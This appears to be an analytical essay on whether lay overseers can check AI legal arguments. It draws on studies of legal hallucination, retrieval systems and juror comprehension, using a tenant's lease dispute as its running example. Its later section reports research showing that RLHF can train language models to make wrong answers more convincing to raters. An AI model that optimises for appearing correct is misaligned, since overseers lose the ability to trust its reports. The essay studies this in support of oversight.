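A non-expert can count the 16 days, but might need legal expertise to know which date to count from. The 14 days may run from when the tenant sent the message, when it arrived, or when the landlord read it. If the landlord took three days to open the message, counting from the day of reading gives 13 days instead of 16.

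Overseers who did not witness the events have to check the facts against a record, which may be very long. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, worked with transcripts of sworn testimony that averaged about 3,760 lines. In one example, a summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy, but the passage it cited contained the $10 million figure and nothing about life insurance. A reader who checked only the number in the cited passage would have missed the problem.

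Models are good at extracting details such as dates and fees. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models on material from Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 extracted these details in 101 cases with an average accuracy of 98.1%, and ordinary code then calculated the deadlines.

### Legal terms and precedents

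The tenant should look for a definition of "written notice" before asking whether a text message would ordinarily count as one. Many statutes and contracts have a section that defines their terms, and it may define notice as a letter delivered to the landlord's address. Step 3 would then be wrong. The check is quick for someone who knows that such sections exist, but step 3 doesn't mention them. It relies on the ordinary meaning of "writing", which makes a search for another meaning seem unnecessary.

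"Uninhabitable" and "caused" are less likely to have a definition that settles the case. To judge "uninhabitable", the tenant would need to know how courts have treated broken heating and whether a couple of electric heaters make a difference. To judge "caused", it would help to know something about boilers, which is the only part an engineer could answer, and whether the law treats a person who prevented maintenance as having caused the breakdown that followed.

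Ordinary usage can make a wrong classification look right. In one problem that Mishra and colleagues used, Marla has come from Montana to Denver for a two-year programme. Her legal home is Denver if she intends to stay there indefinitely, and in law she does, because her plans for after the programme are unclear. Many models answered Montana, reasoning that two years is a definite period. A lay overseer would probably accept that reasoning, because it uses "indefinitely" as most people do.

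The written part of the Polish exam tested this kind of work by asking candidates for the Chamber to identify the right legal provisions, apply them to a set of facts and write a judgment. Karp and colleagues submitted judgments by three models to the official examiners, and also had GPT-4o grade them using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50.

| Model | Examiners: legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: legal provisions (of 30) | Examiners: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) |
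|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4.1, which had been almost perfect at finding dates and fees, received no marks for its use of the law. The models cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and GPT-4.1 analysed a legal problem that the case did not contain. All of them had access to a library of statutes and past rulings. The examiners knew they were marking AI work, which may have made them stricter, although they denied being stricter.

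The marks are out of date, because the models are from 2025 and current ones are much stronger. The examiners' first reaction is more relevant to lay overseers. They admitted that the judgments had initially seemed legally valid to them because the format and language were so good. They found the errors by reading closely and drawing on years of practice in public procurement law, which a non-expert doesn't have.

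Checking a precedent takes a similar kind of knowledge. An AI may cite a real decision, describe it accurately, and still be wrong that it resembles the case at hand. One research attorney told Cheong and colleagues about asking an AI tool for the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a case that involved a mistrial but did not address that issue, since the mistrial had occurred at the defendant's first trial and the decision was about a later one.

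In the lease example, suppose the landlord in the cited decision had replied "I'll send someone on Monday", and the court accepted the text message because the reply proved that the landlord had read it. Our tenant's landlord never replied. The two cases look almost identical, and this difference matters only because of the court's reason. A tenant who reads the decision can at least look for that reason and check whether it holds for their own message. This check works well when the judge states one clear reason, but many judges give several or leave the main one implicit.

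### Missing exceptions

All of these checks start from something in the argument, such as a citation, a date or a word, so they can miss an exception that the AI left out. If the AI left out step 5, the tenant could still notice, because the "unless" is in the same sentence as the conditions. But suppose a separate section, forty pages later, takes the right away from any tenant who has refused access for servicing in the past year, and the lease rule does not refer to it. To find that section, the tenant would have to search the rest of the statute, then the regulations, then the court decisions. Finding nothing would not show that there are no other exceptions, so the tenant would not know when to stop. A housing lawyer who has seen other tenants lose because of that section might not need to search, because they can check the argument against what they know defeats this kind of claim.

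A tool can supply a list like that when the relevant material is in one document. In a prototype built by Farzi and colleagues, a model first extracts the key facts from a transcript, each with its page and line. The system then compares a summary with the list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing, so a reader can see what the summary omits without opening the transcript. Farzi and colleagues built the prototype for legal professionals and do not report testing it with users. If the model overlooks a fact when making the list, that fact won't be marked as missing. Exceptions to a rule are harder to list than facts in a transcript, because they can be anywhere in the law. For common problems, a tenants' advice charity could list the exceptions by hand.

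Automated checkers also have trouble with omissions. In early 2025, Mishra and colleagues reported that GPT-4o found between 84% and 91% of the flawed premises in chains of legal reasoning, depending on which model had written the chain. But they also reported that such checkers struggle to judge whether a set of true premises is sufficient. More recent evidence suggests that omission is still a problem for the models that write the arguments. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Hicks recommends a free website for catching fake citations, but "A lawyer who knows the client and the case" for catching these mistakes.

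If a user leaves out a fact, the model can miss an exception that depends on it, as when the tenant never mentions the refused service visit. Ideally, the model would ask for the missing fact. However, Lou and Shin cite 2025 research in which training models to reason better made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the information. If the model doesn't ask, the tenant who left out the visit has to notice that step 5 is missing.

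### Whether retrieval and links solve the problem

*Retrieval-augmented generation* helps with the easier checks. A system that uses it searches a collection of documents, writes its answer from what it finds, and can link each claim to its source. A proper legal database contains no invented cases, and a link takes the tenant straight to the passage. In the Japanese bar exam study, every model hallucinated less when the prompt included the relevant law. *Commit or Abstain?* cites older tests in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal questions, while commercial retrieval tools did so on 17% to 33%.

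But retrieval has not eliminated the errors. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on Luxembourg's civil code. The most reliable system used GPT-5, and about 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers contained at least one unsupported claim. For the worst systems, which used a small Llama model, nearly half of answers did. On a further set of questions written by a legal expert, the GPT-5 system had error rates of 22.5% and 33.8%. These figures are rough, because in places more answers are counted as having a directly contradicted claim than as having any unsupported claim, which should be impossible under the paper's definitions. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so today's best systems may do better.

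The GPT-5 system's answers on the GDPR contained about 18 claims each, and on average 1.5% of the claims in an answer were unsupported. Although a fifth of the answers contained an unsupported claim, someone who checked one random claim per answer would have found one only 1.5% of the time. Checking all 18 would be far more effective, but that is a lot of reading for one question, and longer arguments would require more.

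Some errors stem from a false premise in the question. Das and colleagues included such questions in their test, such as how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. The tenant could easily ask "How many days after texting my landlord can I leave?", which assumes that a text message counts as notice. Lou and Shin worry about this problem because people without lawyers often have mistaken beliefs about the law. On the expert's false-premise questions, the GPT-5 system made an unsupported claim in about 31% of its answers on the GDPR and 32% on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

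*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points out that a model may also retrieve the authoritative text and still misstate what a court decided, or credit a legal standard to the wrong authority. Because the link is real even though the claim is false, a reader has to follow it to find the error, and people don't always do that. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

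Links help least when the argument leaves out an exception, because there is no claim to attach a link to. The tenant should ask the system whether there are any exceptions, and a good system might well find the section on refused access. But the tenant would still have to trust that the system's list of exceptions was complete.

### What people do in practice

Most people who describe using AI for a legal problem do not mention checking the answer. For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 first-person accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. Only 17.3% reported checking the answer independently, whether with another model, an authoritative source or a professional. Separately, in 19.6% of the threads, the person asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice before acting on it. The study found a sign of risk in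 46.8% of the accounts, such as a false citation, harmful guidance or heavy reliance on the AI without a lawyer.

More people probably check than the study found, because some may check without saying so. But people who write about their case on Reddit are hardly typical, and the data leave out those who relied on a chatbot and told nobody. The study is therefore better evidence of how people check than of how many do.

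Fifteen of the accounts described putting the same question to several models and comparing the answers. This takes minutes, needs no legal knowledge, and may expose an invented case if only one model cites it. It works less well for checking legal terms and exceptions, because two chatbots that agree may both have missed the same thing. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested often agreed with one another but not with the court.

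The problem with asking strangers is that the forums where posts get more replies have less expertise. Posts in technology forums got an average of 38.4 replies, compared with 2.5 in legal forums. But 11.3% of the replies in the technology forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 65.9% in the legal forums.

Owens and colleagues argue that users can assess whether the AI's advice looks like something a lawyer would write and whether it seems likely to work, but not whether it is legally correct, since that takes the expertise they went to the AI for. The advice does sometimes work. One person reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving an AI-drafted letter that cited the law, though the person and the landlord may never have found out whether the letter was right about the law.

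## How well jurors understand and apply legal rules

A juror's job resembles that of the tenant checking the boiler argument. The court judge (the official who runs the trial) states a legal rule, and people without legal training decide whether the facts satisfy its elements and whether an exception applies. Researchers have studied jurors for about fifty years, which makes them the best-studied non-experts who apply rules to cases. Most of the studies test whether jurors understand the court judge's statements about the law, which Americans usually call *instructions* and the British call *directions*.

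Applying legal rules can be a big job for jurors. *Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) describes the trial of Elizabeth Holmes, an entrepreneur who faced eleven fraud and conspiracy charges over her company's blood-testing technology. The jurors spent 18 weeks in court, heard more than thirty witnesses and received nearly forty pages of instructions. After 14 hours of discussion, they asked to take the instructions home, and the judge refused. One juror had made a worksheet listing what a conviction required on each count, and the jurors worked from photocopies of it. They convicted Holmes on four counts.

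Jurors have several advantages over an AI's overseer. The court judge, who is supposed to be neutral, picks out the relevant rule for them. They watch witnesses testify and hear lawyers, and sometimes expert witnesses, for both sides, much as the judge in an AI debate hears two advocates. They also discuss the case before deciding. An overseer usually reads alone and may learn what the rule says from the same AI that is arguing about it. But an overseer can reread the argument and look things up, which jurors often can't.

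These studies mostly test whether people understand a rule, whereas an overseer has to notice when an argument misapplies one. The studies don't test this by giving jurors an argument with a mistake in it. People will struggle to spot such a mistake if they misunderstand the rule, and they may miss it even if they understand the rule.

### How much jurors understand

Steele and Thornburg's *Jury Instructions* summarises the best-known early study, which Robert and Veda Charrow published in 1979. Thirty-five people on jury duty in Maryland explained 14 standard civil instructions in their own words, and the Charrows used the participants' mistakes to identify features of the wording that caused trouble, such as multiple negatives.

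Steele and Thornburg then ran a similar test on 60 people waiting for jury service in Dallas. Each person heard five taped instructions, once each, and explained them aloud. Steele and Thornburg had listed the legally significant parts of each instruction and scored each part as correct, wrong or missing. With the standard wording, people got 12.85% of the parts right. That figure probably understates how much jurors understand, because anyone who understood a point but didn't mention it got no credit, and few people can repeat everything in a legal paragraph they have heard once.

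The Michigan Juror Comprehension Project avoided both problems by giving a true-or-false questionnaire to people who had just served on real criminal trials. Kramer and Koenig (1990), in *Do Jurors Understand Criminal Jury Instructions?*, report answers from 600 people in Detroit and Lansing. The project asked jurors to answer every question, including those about instructions they had not heard, so Kramer and Koenig could compare jurors who had heard an instruction with people who had not. For instructions that every criminal jury hears, the comparison group was people on jury duty who never sat on a trial. Some of the results were:

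| Statement | Correct without the instruction | Correct after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable doubt is based on common sense (true) | 69% | 85% |
| Any possibility of innocence, however slight, is a reasonable doubt (false) | 24% | 25% |
| A guilty verdict requires 100% certainty (false) | 27% | 31% |
| Premeditated murder does not require an intent to kill (false) | 64% | 66% |
| Second-degree murder requires premeditation (false) | 72% | 84% |
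| Voluntary manslaughter is a killing in the heat of strong emotion (true) | 68% | 89% |

Guessing would produce about 50%, so a score of 25% suggests that most people believed the wrong answer, and hearing the instruction hardly changed that. Kramer and Koenig admit that the questions about certainty may have been unfair, since the instruction describes reasonable doubt without using quantities. The errors about intent are harder to explain this way. Intent is an element of premeditated murder, and a third of the jurors who had just heard the instruction got that question wrong.

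Of the 22 questions with enough data, the instruction reliably improved answers to eight, worsened answers to one and made no reliable difference to thirteen. The project had picked instructions that court judges considered troublesome, so jurors presumably understand many other instructions better.

Jurors can be confused even about whether every element of a claim must be proved. Steele and Thornburg describe a Missouri case, *Teaney v. City of St. Joseph*, in which the jury sent out a note because it was unsure whether the plaintiff had to prove all the elements or only some. The judge pointed out that the elements were joined by "and". Everyone agreed that this was accurate, but an appeal court held that the judge should not have elaborated on an approved instruction.

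The most cited British figures come from *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), a report by Cheryl Thomas for the Ministry of Justice. According to the Scottish Government's research review *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, 243 people on jury duty at the court in Winchester who had not been picked for a trial watched an hour-long film of a case involving self-defence and deliberated for up to 20 minutes. The Irish Times' *Juries 'confused by instructions'* reports that 31% identified both legal questions the judge had told them to answer, 48% identified one and about a fifth identified neither.

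Those jurors only had to know what the questions were, not answer them correctly, so 31% may overstate how many could have applied the law of self-defence to a difficult case. The figure may also be too low, because a juror can follow a rule sensibly without remembering how the judge divided it into questions.

### Restating a rule and applying it

The tenant could recite conditions (a), (b) and (c) without knowing whether a text message counts as written notice. Juror studies use different tests for these abilities. In a recall or recognition test, jurors recall or identify what the court judge said. In a paraphrase test, like the Charrows', they explain it in their own words. In a test of *applied comprehension*, they have to apply the rule correctly to facts, often in a new scenario.

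Rewritten instructions can improve scores on one of these tests without reliably improving them on another. The Scottish Government describes an experiment in which Laurence Severance and Elizabeth Loftus gave 216 psychology students either standard or rewritten instructions in a burglary case. Students with the rewritten version were better at applying the law to a new scenario, but did not do reliably better on a multiple-choice test. Among 306 people from the community, the rewritten version reliably improved results only on the instruction about previous convictions.

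None of the tests is very good by itself. Jurors may paraphrase an instruction from memory without understanding it well, and they may guess a true-or-false answer. Application tests come closest to measuring what an overseer needs, but a juror can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, or understand a rule and ignore it. Baguley, Masser and McKimmie (2020), in *Re-evaluating how to measure jurors’ comprehension and application of jury instructions*, conclude that current tests make it difficult to know how well jurors understand their instructions.

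Jurors' own reports of how well they understood their instructions are much more positive than their test results. McKimmie, Antrobus and Baguley, in *Objective and subjective comprehension of jury instructions in criminal trials*, cite surveys in which 95% of jurors in New South Wales said they understood the instructions mostly or completely, and 85% in New Zealand thought the instructions were clear. In their own survey of 33 jurors after criminal trials in Brisbane, jurors rated their understanding of "beyond reasonable doubt" at 6.6 out of 7 on average, but only 13 explained it correctly. Twenty correctly explained which side had to prove its case.

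In that survey, jurors who felt they understood the burden of proof better tended to explain it better, but the correlation was 0.41, which leaves about 83% of the variation unexplained. Jurors who reported more understanding also reported relying more on additional factors when deciding, and they thought better of the prosecution's case. McKimmie and colleagues conclude that jurors say they understand the directions but do not appear to use them to reach a decision. They suggest that feeling sure of the law may make people think less carefully and convict more readily.

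This evidence is weak, because only 33 of the 151 jurors who received a survey replied, and it cannot show which came first. Jurors who found the prosecution convincing may have felt surer about everything. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* reports a more direct sign that people overlook directions. The judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. When they summarised the instructions, 6.5% mentioned the warning, and 25% later said they did not remember receiving one.

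An overseer's statement that "I follow the argument" is therefore only weak evidence that they do. A better check would be to pose a short scenario with one fact changed, such as asking the tenant what happens if the landlord sends a repairer on day 13.

### Plain wording

The most obvious remedy is to write the rule more clearly. The Charrows rewrote their 14 instructions and tested them on another 48 people on jury duty, whose comprehension scores were 35% to 41% higher, depending on the measure. Amiram Elwork and colleagues tested 314 adults, each on the instructions for one of two criminal cases. In the harder case, an attempted murder with an insanity defence, people answered 51% of the questions correctly with the original wording, 66% after one rewrite and 80% after a second. In the burglary case, one rewrite raised the score from 65% to 80%. Steele and Thornburg's rewrite nearly doubled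 the score, from 12.85% to 24.59%, but three quarters of the parts were still wrong or missing.

The Scottish Government considers the evidence for plainly worded jury instructions overwhelming. It found two linked studies that showed no benefit, but their "simplified" instruction was a single 52-word sentence.

A larger analysis is less encouraging. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises work by Chantelle Baguley, Blake McKimmie and Barbara Masser, who in 2017 pooled 121 instructions from 75 studies with 12,184 participants. They coded how complex each instruction was, including in its language, concepts, length and amount of supplementary material around the key points, and whether its content leaned towards conviction or acquittal. If mock jurors were applying an instruction, their verdicts should have leaned the same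 way as its content.

Verdicts followed the instructions when the concepts were simpler and there was less supplementary material. Neither simpler language, a shorter text, nor a written copy was associated with any improvement.

These results conflict with the earlier studies less than they seem to, because most of those studies asked people to explain the law or answer questions about it, while the pooled analysis looked at verdicts. Replacing "uninhabitable" with "not fit to live in" in the lease rule would let more tenants explain what condition (a) means, but it would not help a tenant with two electric heaters decide whether the flat meets it.

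The pooled analysis also has weaknesses. It compares instructions from different studies, and simple concepts may tend to come with simple cases. Verdicts are a crude measure of understanding, since a juror may convict because of the evidence rather than the instruction. I trust the analysis more as evidence that difficult concepts are a large part of the problem than as evidence that wording doesn't matter.

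Simplifying an instruction can accidentally change the law it states, which is why most of the successful studies had legal advisers check their rewrites. Shortening is also risky, because in the pooled analysis instructions with less information went with harsher verdicts, whichever side their content favored. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors who have less to consider feel less doubt. In the terms used earlier for overseers, such jurors would accept a conclusion more readily without discriminating any better. This is also a reason to be wary of an AI's short summary of a rule, which may leave the tenant surer without knowing more.

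A fuller direction sometimes works better. *Evaluating witness testimony* compared two directions to mock jurors about the reliability of eyewitnesses. The basic direction gave warnings, such as that an honest witness can be wrong, without background or examples. The "training" direction did more to change what jurors knew about memory and helped them apply that knowledge to the case.

### Hearing the rule first, and taking notes

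Judges traditionally explain the law after the evidence, when jurors have already spent days or weeks deciding what matters. Explaining it beforehand as well seems to help. In one experiment that the Scottish Government describes, 125 people watched a murder trial lasting two and a half hours and then applied the law to ten new scenarios, among other tests. Everyone did poorly, but those who heard the law explained both before and after the evidence did better than those who heard it only afterwards. Hearing it only beforehand made no difference.

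Some lawyers worry that early directions make jurors decide too soon. The two experiments that tested this found no sign of it, and in one, jurors who heard the law first were more likely to put off deciding.

In another experiment, Lynne ForsterLee and Irwin Horowitz measured something close to discrimination. They showed 120 people a civil trial in which some plaintiffs had better claims than others. People who heard the law first were better at telling the strong claims from the weak ones, and those who also took notes did best. Similarly, the tenant could read the lease rule before reading the AI's argument about it. None of these studies tested that, but it takes almost no extra effort.

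Notes mainly help people remember evidence. In a study with 195 mock jurors, a full transcript helped jurors recall the evidence about as well as their own notes did. But only the juries that took notes got better at deciding which plaintiffs should receive compensation, and how much. Perhaps the transcript was too long to search, or writing notes made jurors choose what mattered. An overseer already has the argument in writing, so needs a memory aid less, but choosing what matters may still help when the argument is long.

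In a mock trial with 480 people, taking notes did not help non-experts understand the DNA evidence better, though 92% of those who took notes found them helpful.

### Written directions and routes to verdict

Written directions help with memory. In Thomas's experiment, the share of jurors who identified both legal questions rose from 31% to 48% when they had the directions in writing. Michigan jurors with written copies averaged 57.8% on the questionnaire, compared with 49.3% for the rest. Few juries had copies, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

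A *route to verdict* is a written sequence of questions that leads jurors through the legal tests to a verdict. Most are about facts, and each answer determines the next step. The best direct comparison of routes to verdict with ordinary written directions is an Australian experiment by Therese Ede and Jane Goodman-Delahunty, which the Scottish Government describes in detail. They showed 183 people an hour-long trial performed by actors and gave each person a written summary of the directions, a route to verdict, or neither. They tested participants with simple questions about what the law was and complex ones that required them to understand and apply it.

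| | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Better than no aid | No reliable difference |
| Route to verdict | Little difference | Better than no aid |

The pattern makes sense. A written summary lets jurors reread the law, so they can recognise a correct statement of it, but they still have to work out which facts are relevant to which parts. A route to verdict makes many of those connections for them, and they can use it without being able to state the law.

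The experiment was limited because nobody deliberated and people could get some of the true-or-false questions right by guessing. But a study of real jurors found a similar pattern. *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law* (Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues, 2020) compared 287 jurors from 45 trials in New Zealand, where judges build the law into a series of factual questions, with 176 jurors from 41 trials in Australia, who received standard directions. The New Zealand jurors were better at applying legal concepts to new scenarios, but not reliably better at recognising or explaining the concepts. Spivak and colleagues adjusted for differences such as education and length of trial, but no study can fully adjust for the differences between two countries' courts. The scenarios were legally unambiguous, so the study did not test how jurors handle borderline cases.

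Other studies found no benefit. In several, the jurors barely used the aid. One study gave 20 mock juries a decision tree to help them assess DNA evidence. Only seven used it at all, and the two that tried to work through its questions gave up about halfway. In most of these studies the judge never mentioned the aid, so some jurors may not have understood what it was for. Unclear wording is also a problem. In an American death-penalty experiment, a route to verdict improved understanding less than plain directions did, possibly because it never explained what a "mitigating factor" was.

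*Asking the right questions* (Spivak, 2017) set up a much larger comparison of standard, plain-language, checklist and fact-based directions, with 1,007 people on jury duty in Victoria. The Scottish Government reports that, in early results from this line of research, routes to verdict helped only after deliberation, and some juries set them aside.

Breaking a decision into questions can also change the outcome. In *Diverging Decisions?*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) had mock juries decide a defamation case over Zoom. Some juries gave an ordinary verdict, while others answered four factual questions, with reasons, and their answers determined who won. Juries that answered the questions found the defendant not liable 92.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for juries that gave an ordinary verdict.

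That gap exaggerates the effect. Juries that gave an ordinary verdict had to be unanimous, and 8 of those 22 could not agree, while juries that answered questions could decide by majority. With an ordinary verdict, 5 of 22 juries found the defendant *liable*, compared with 2 of 27 with the questions, which is a much smaller difference. In an earlier experiment, other researchers found similar decisions about liability under both formats.

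Still, Burd and colleagues found the same tendency in a separate experiment without deliberation. Seventy-one people answered the four questions individually, and 27 gave the only combination of answers that made the defendant liable. Another eight agreed that the statement was defamatory, harmful and false, but did not find that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, so the claim failed. Some of those eight might have found for the plaintiff if asked for an overall verdict.

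This would not necessarily be a mistake, since a claim with a missing element is supposed to fail. Burd and colleagues point out that the jurors probably did not realise what their answers would lead to, which they see as a loss of power for the jury. They also describe experiments by Sood in which a sequence of questions led to more acquittals without improving people's understanding of the law. In the group experiment, jurors who used the questions were more confident in their verdicts, but the case was ambiguous, so nobody can say whether the extra confidence was deserved.

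### A route to verdict for the tenant

Suppose a housing lawyer writes a route to verdict for the lease rule:

1. Was the home without working heating? If not, the rule does not apply.
2. Did the tenant send the landlord a text message about the boiler? If not, the rule does not apply.
3. Does a text message count as written notice? If not, the rule does not apply.
4. Did 14 days pass after the message without a repair? If not, the rule does not apply.
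5. Would the boiler have kept working if the tenant had allowed the service visit? If so, the rule does not apply. If not, the tenant may end the lease without penalty.

The tenant can answer questions 1, 2 and 4 from experience. Question 5 may need a heating engineer, but not a lawyer. Question 3 still needs legal expertise, and breaking the rule into steps has not made it easier. But the tenant can now see what to ask a lawyer or an advice charity.

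The other questions look factual because the lawyer has already settled the legal part. The lawyer has assumed that a home without heating is uninhabitable (Question 1), that the 14 days run from when the message was sent (Question 4), and that refusing a service counts as causing the damage if the service would have prevented it (Question 5). In Victoria University of Wellington's *verdict on jury reforms*, Yvette Tinsley, one of the researchers on the New Zealand study, says the aim is to "take the law out of the jury's decision-making".

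In a trial, the judge takes the law out of the jury's questions, and the lawyers on both sides can object to the wording. If the tenant asks the AI for a route to verdict, the AI makes those choices itself. It could drop question 3 and go straight from the text message to the 14 days. The tenant would then answer every question correctly and reach a conclusion that depends on a legal claim nobody had checked. A route can also leave out an exception, and the tenant is no better able to notice this than when reading the original argument.

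So the evidence supports only a fairly narrow use of routes to verdict with AI. They should help when someone trustworthy has written the questions in advance, as a tenants' charity or a company's policy team might, but they give much less protection when the advocate writes them.

### The case for juries

These studies often test individuals, but juries decide as groups, and group discussion does correct some mistakes. In a study from the 1970s that Steele and Thornburg describe, 114 experienced jurors in Iowa took a test on jury instructions individually, then retook it in groups of six. The groups scored 10% to 14% better than the average individual, although they had already seen the test. Even so, 86% of the groups with a criminal case gave a wrong answer about what counts as proof of guilt.

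Discussion seems to work better when jurors have the law in writing. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, all with written directions. In 46 of the juries, at least one juror read a direction aloud. According to the Scottish Government, 79% of what the jurors said about the law was accurate, and other jurors corrected about half of the mistakes, leaving about one statement in ten wrong and uncorrected. In an earlier mock-jury study by Phoebe Ellsworth, the jurors had no written directions. About half of their statements about the law were wrong, and other jurors corrected only 12% of those, so more than four statements in ten were wrong and uncorrected. Sometimes a wrong statement replaced a right one. The two studies differed in their trials and methods, so written directions may explain only part of the gap.

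Another defence is that jurors are good at deciding what happened, which is the most important part of their job in many trials. Kramer and Koenig accept that jurors find facts capably. Thomas's report was also favourable overall, finding "little evidence that juries are not fair" (quoted in Slaw's *Are Juries Fair?*). But much of that report was about whether juries treat defendants of different ethnic groups alike, and a jury could do that while consistently misunderstanding the law on self-defence.

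Jurors' agreement with the court judge seems a better test, because the judge has heard the same evidence and knows the law, but it needs the same correction for chance as agreement between graders. Solicitors Journal's *Young people the best at understanding judges* reports that Crown Court juries in England and Wales convicted 63% of white and Asian defendants. If a jury and a judge each convicted 63% of defendants at random, they would agree about 53% of the time. Agreement is also easy to reach when the evidence is strong, and many trials depend on who is telling the truth rather than on what a legal term covers.

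Trood, Spivak and Ogloff examined how often juries and court judges agreed in the New Zealand and Australian trials. They expected more agreement where jurors had received fact-based questions, because those jurors had applied the law better in test scenarios, but they did not find this. With 86 trials in total, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Ratings of how well jurors understood the directions were higher with the fact-based questions, and higher ratings predicted more agreement. This is some evidence that understanding the law affects verdicts in real trials.

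## How a single argument or explanation misleads its reader

A tenant who reads the AI's argument about the boiler has less help than a juror, but can check the dates and perhaps the quotations. On other points, such as whether a text message counts as written notice, the tenant mostly has to go by how fluent, complete and confident the argument sounds.

These are reasonable signs when a person wrote the argument. Someone who can set out six clear steps about tenancy law has probably studied some, and someone who hasn't will often make that obvious. Language models weaken this connection because their inventions often have the same tone and fluency as their correct statements, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Completeness is a particularly poor sign in arguments about rules, since leaving out an exception makes an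 argument tidier.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a convincing argument should count:

odds that the answer is right after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing argument | right answer) / P(convincing argument | wrong answer)

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 3 to 1 before the reader sees its argument. It gives a convincing argument for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the odds to 3 × 0.9/0.8 = 3.375 to 1, or a probability of about 77%. A reader who ends up 95% sure is much too confident. If the AI argues equally well for right and wrong answers, a convincing argument should not change the reader's confidence at all.

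### Training on approval

Training can make wrong arguments more convincing without anyone intending it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. The trouble is that raters reward what looks right to them. If a model is right a fraction p of the time, and raters approve a fraction r of its right answers and w of its wrong ones, then

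approval = p·r + (1 − p)·w

If a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 54 + 16 = 70% of its answers overall. Raising its accuracy to 70% would raise approval to 63 + 12 = 75%. Keeping accuracy at 60% but making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 55% of them would raise approval to 54 + 22 = 76%. Training based only on approval would therefore reward the second change slightly more.

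Each extra point of accuracy adds r − w points of approval, where r − w is the rater's discrimination. The worse raters are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less approval the model gains from being right, and it gains none if they can't tell them apart at all.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train a model on programming problems and questions about reading passages, both of which a computer can score. Skilled people then judged its outputs from before and after training. To compare how often people approved wrong outputs, the researchers used only problems that both versions of the model had got wrong. On both tasks, training made the model better at convincing people, out of proportion to any improvement in correctness.

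That experiment used models that are now old, and neither task involved applying a rule to a case. It is good evidence that the incentive in the formula has real effects, but weak evidence of how large those effects are in current models.

### Explanations and acceptance

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can follow an argument but usually can't solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in maths, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The table shows what each of the five groups of 25 saw and how often it accepted the answers.

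| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and the model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

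Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations mainly persuaded them. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers barely more often than wrong ones, and every kind of explanation widened that gap. Acceptance of wrong answers was 58% with the one-sided argument and 54% with no explanation, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance.

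The results look worse on problems that participants said they did not know how to solve, which is the position most overseers would be in. Participants shown the one-sided argument judged 51% of the answers to these problems correctly, and those shown only the answer judged 47% correctly. In both groups, more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the raw reasoning, even though a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it wasn't a record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached it. Participants also accepted the most wrong answers when they were shown the one-sided argument.

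Participants who saw the raw reasoning judged answers less accurately when they found it helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the reasoning helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. This pattern was much weaker with summaries, and with the other two kinds of explanation people judged more accurately when they felt helped. Some participants may also have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer. So the tenant's feeling of having understood the AI isn't evidence that it is right, or a reliable warning that it is wrong.

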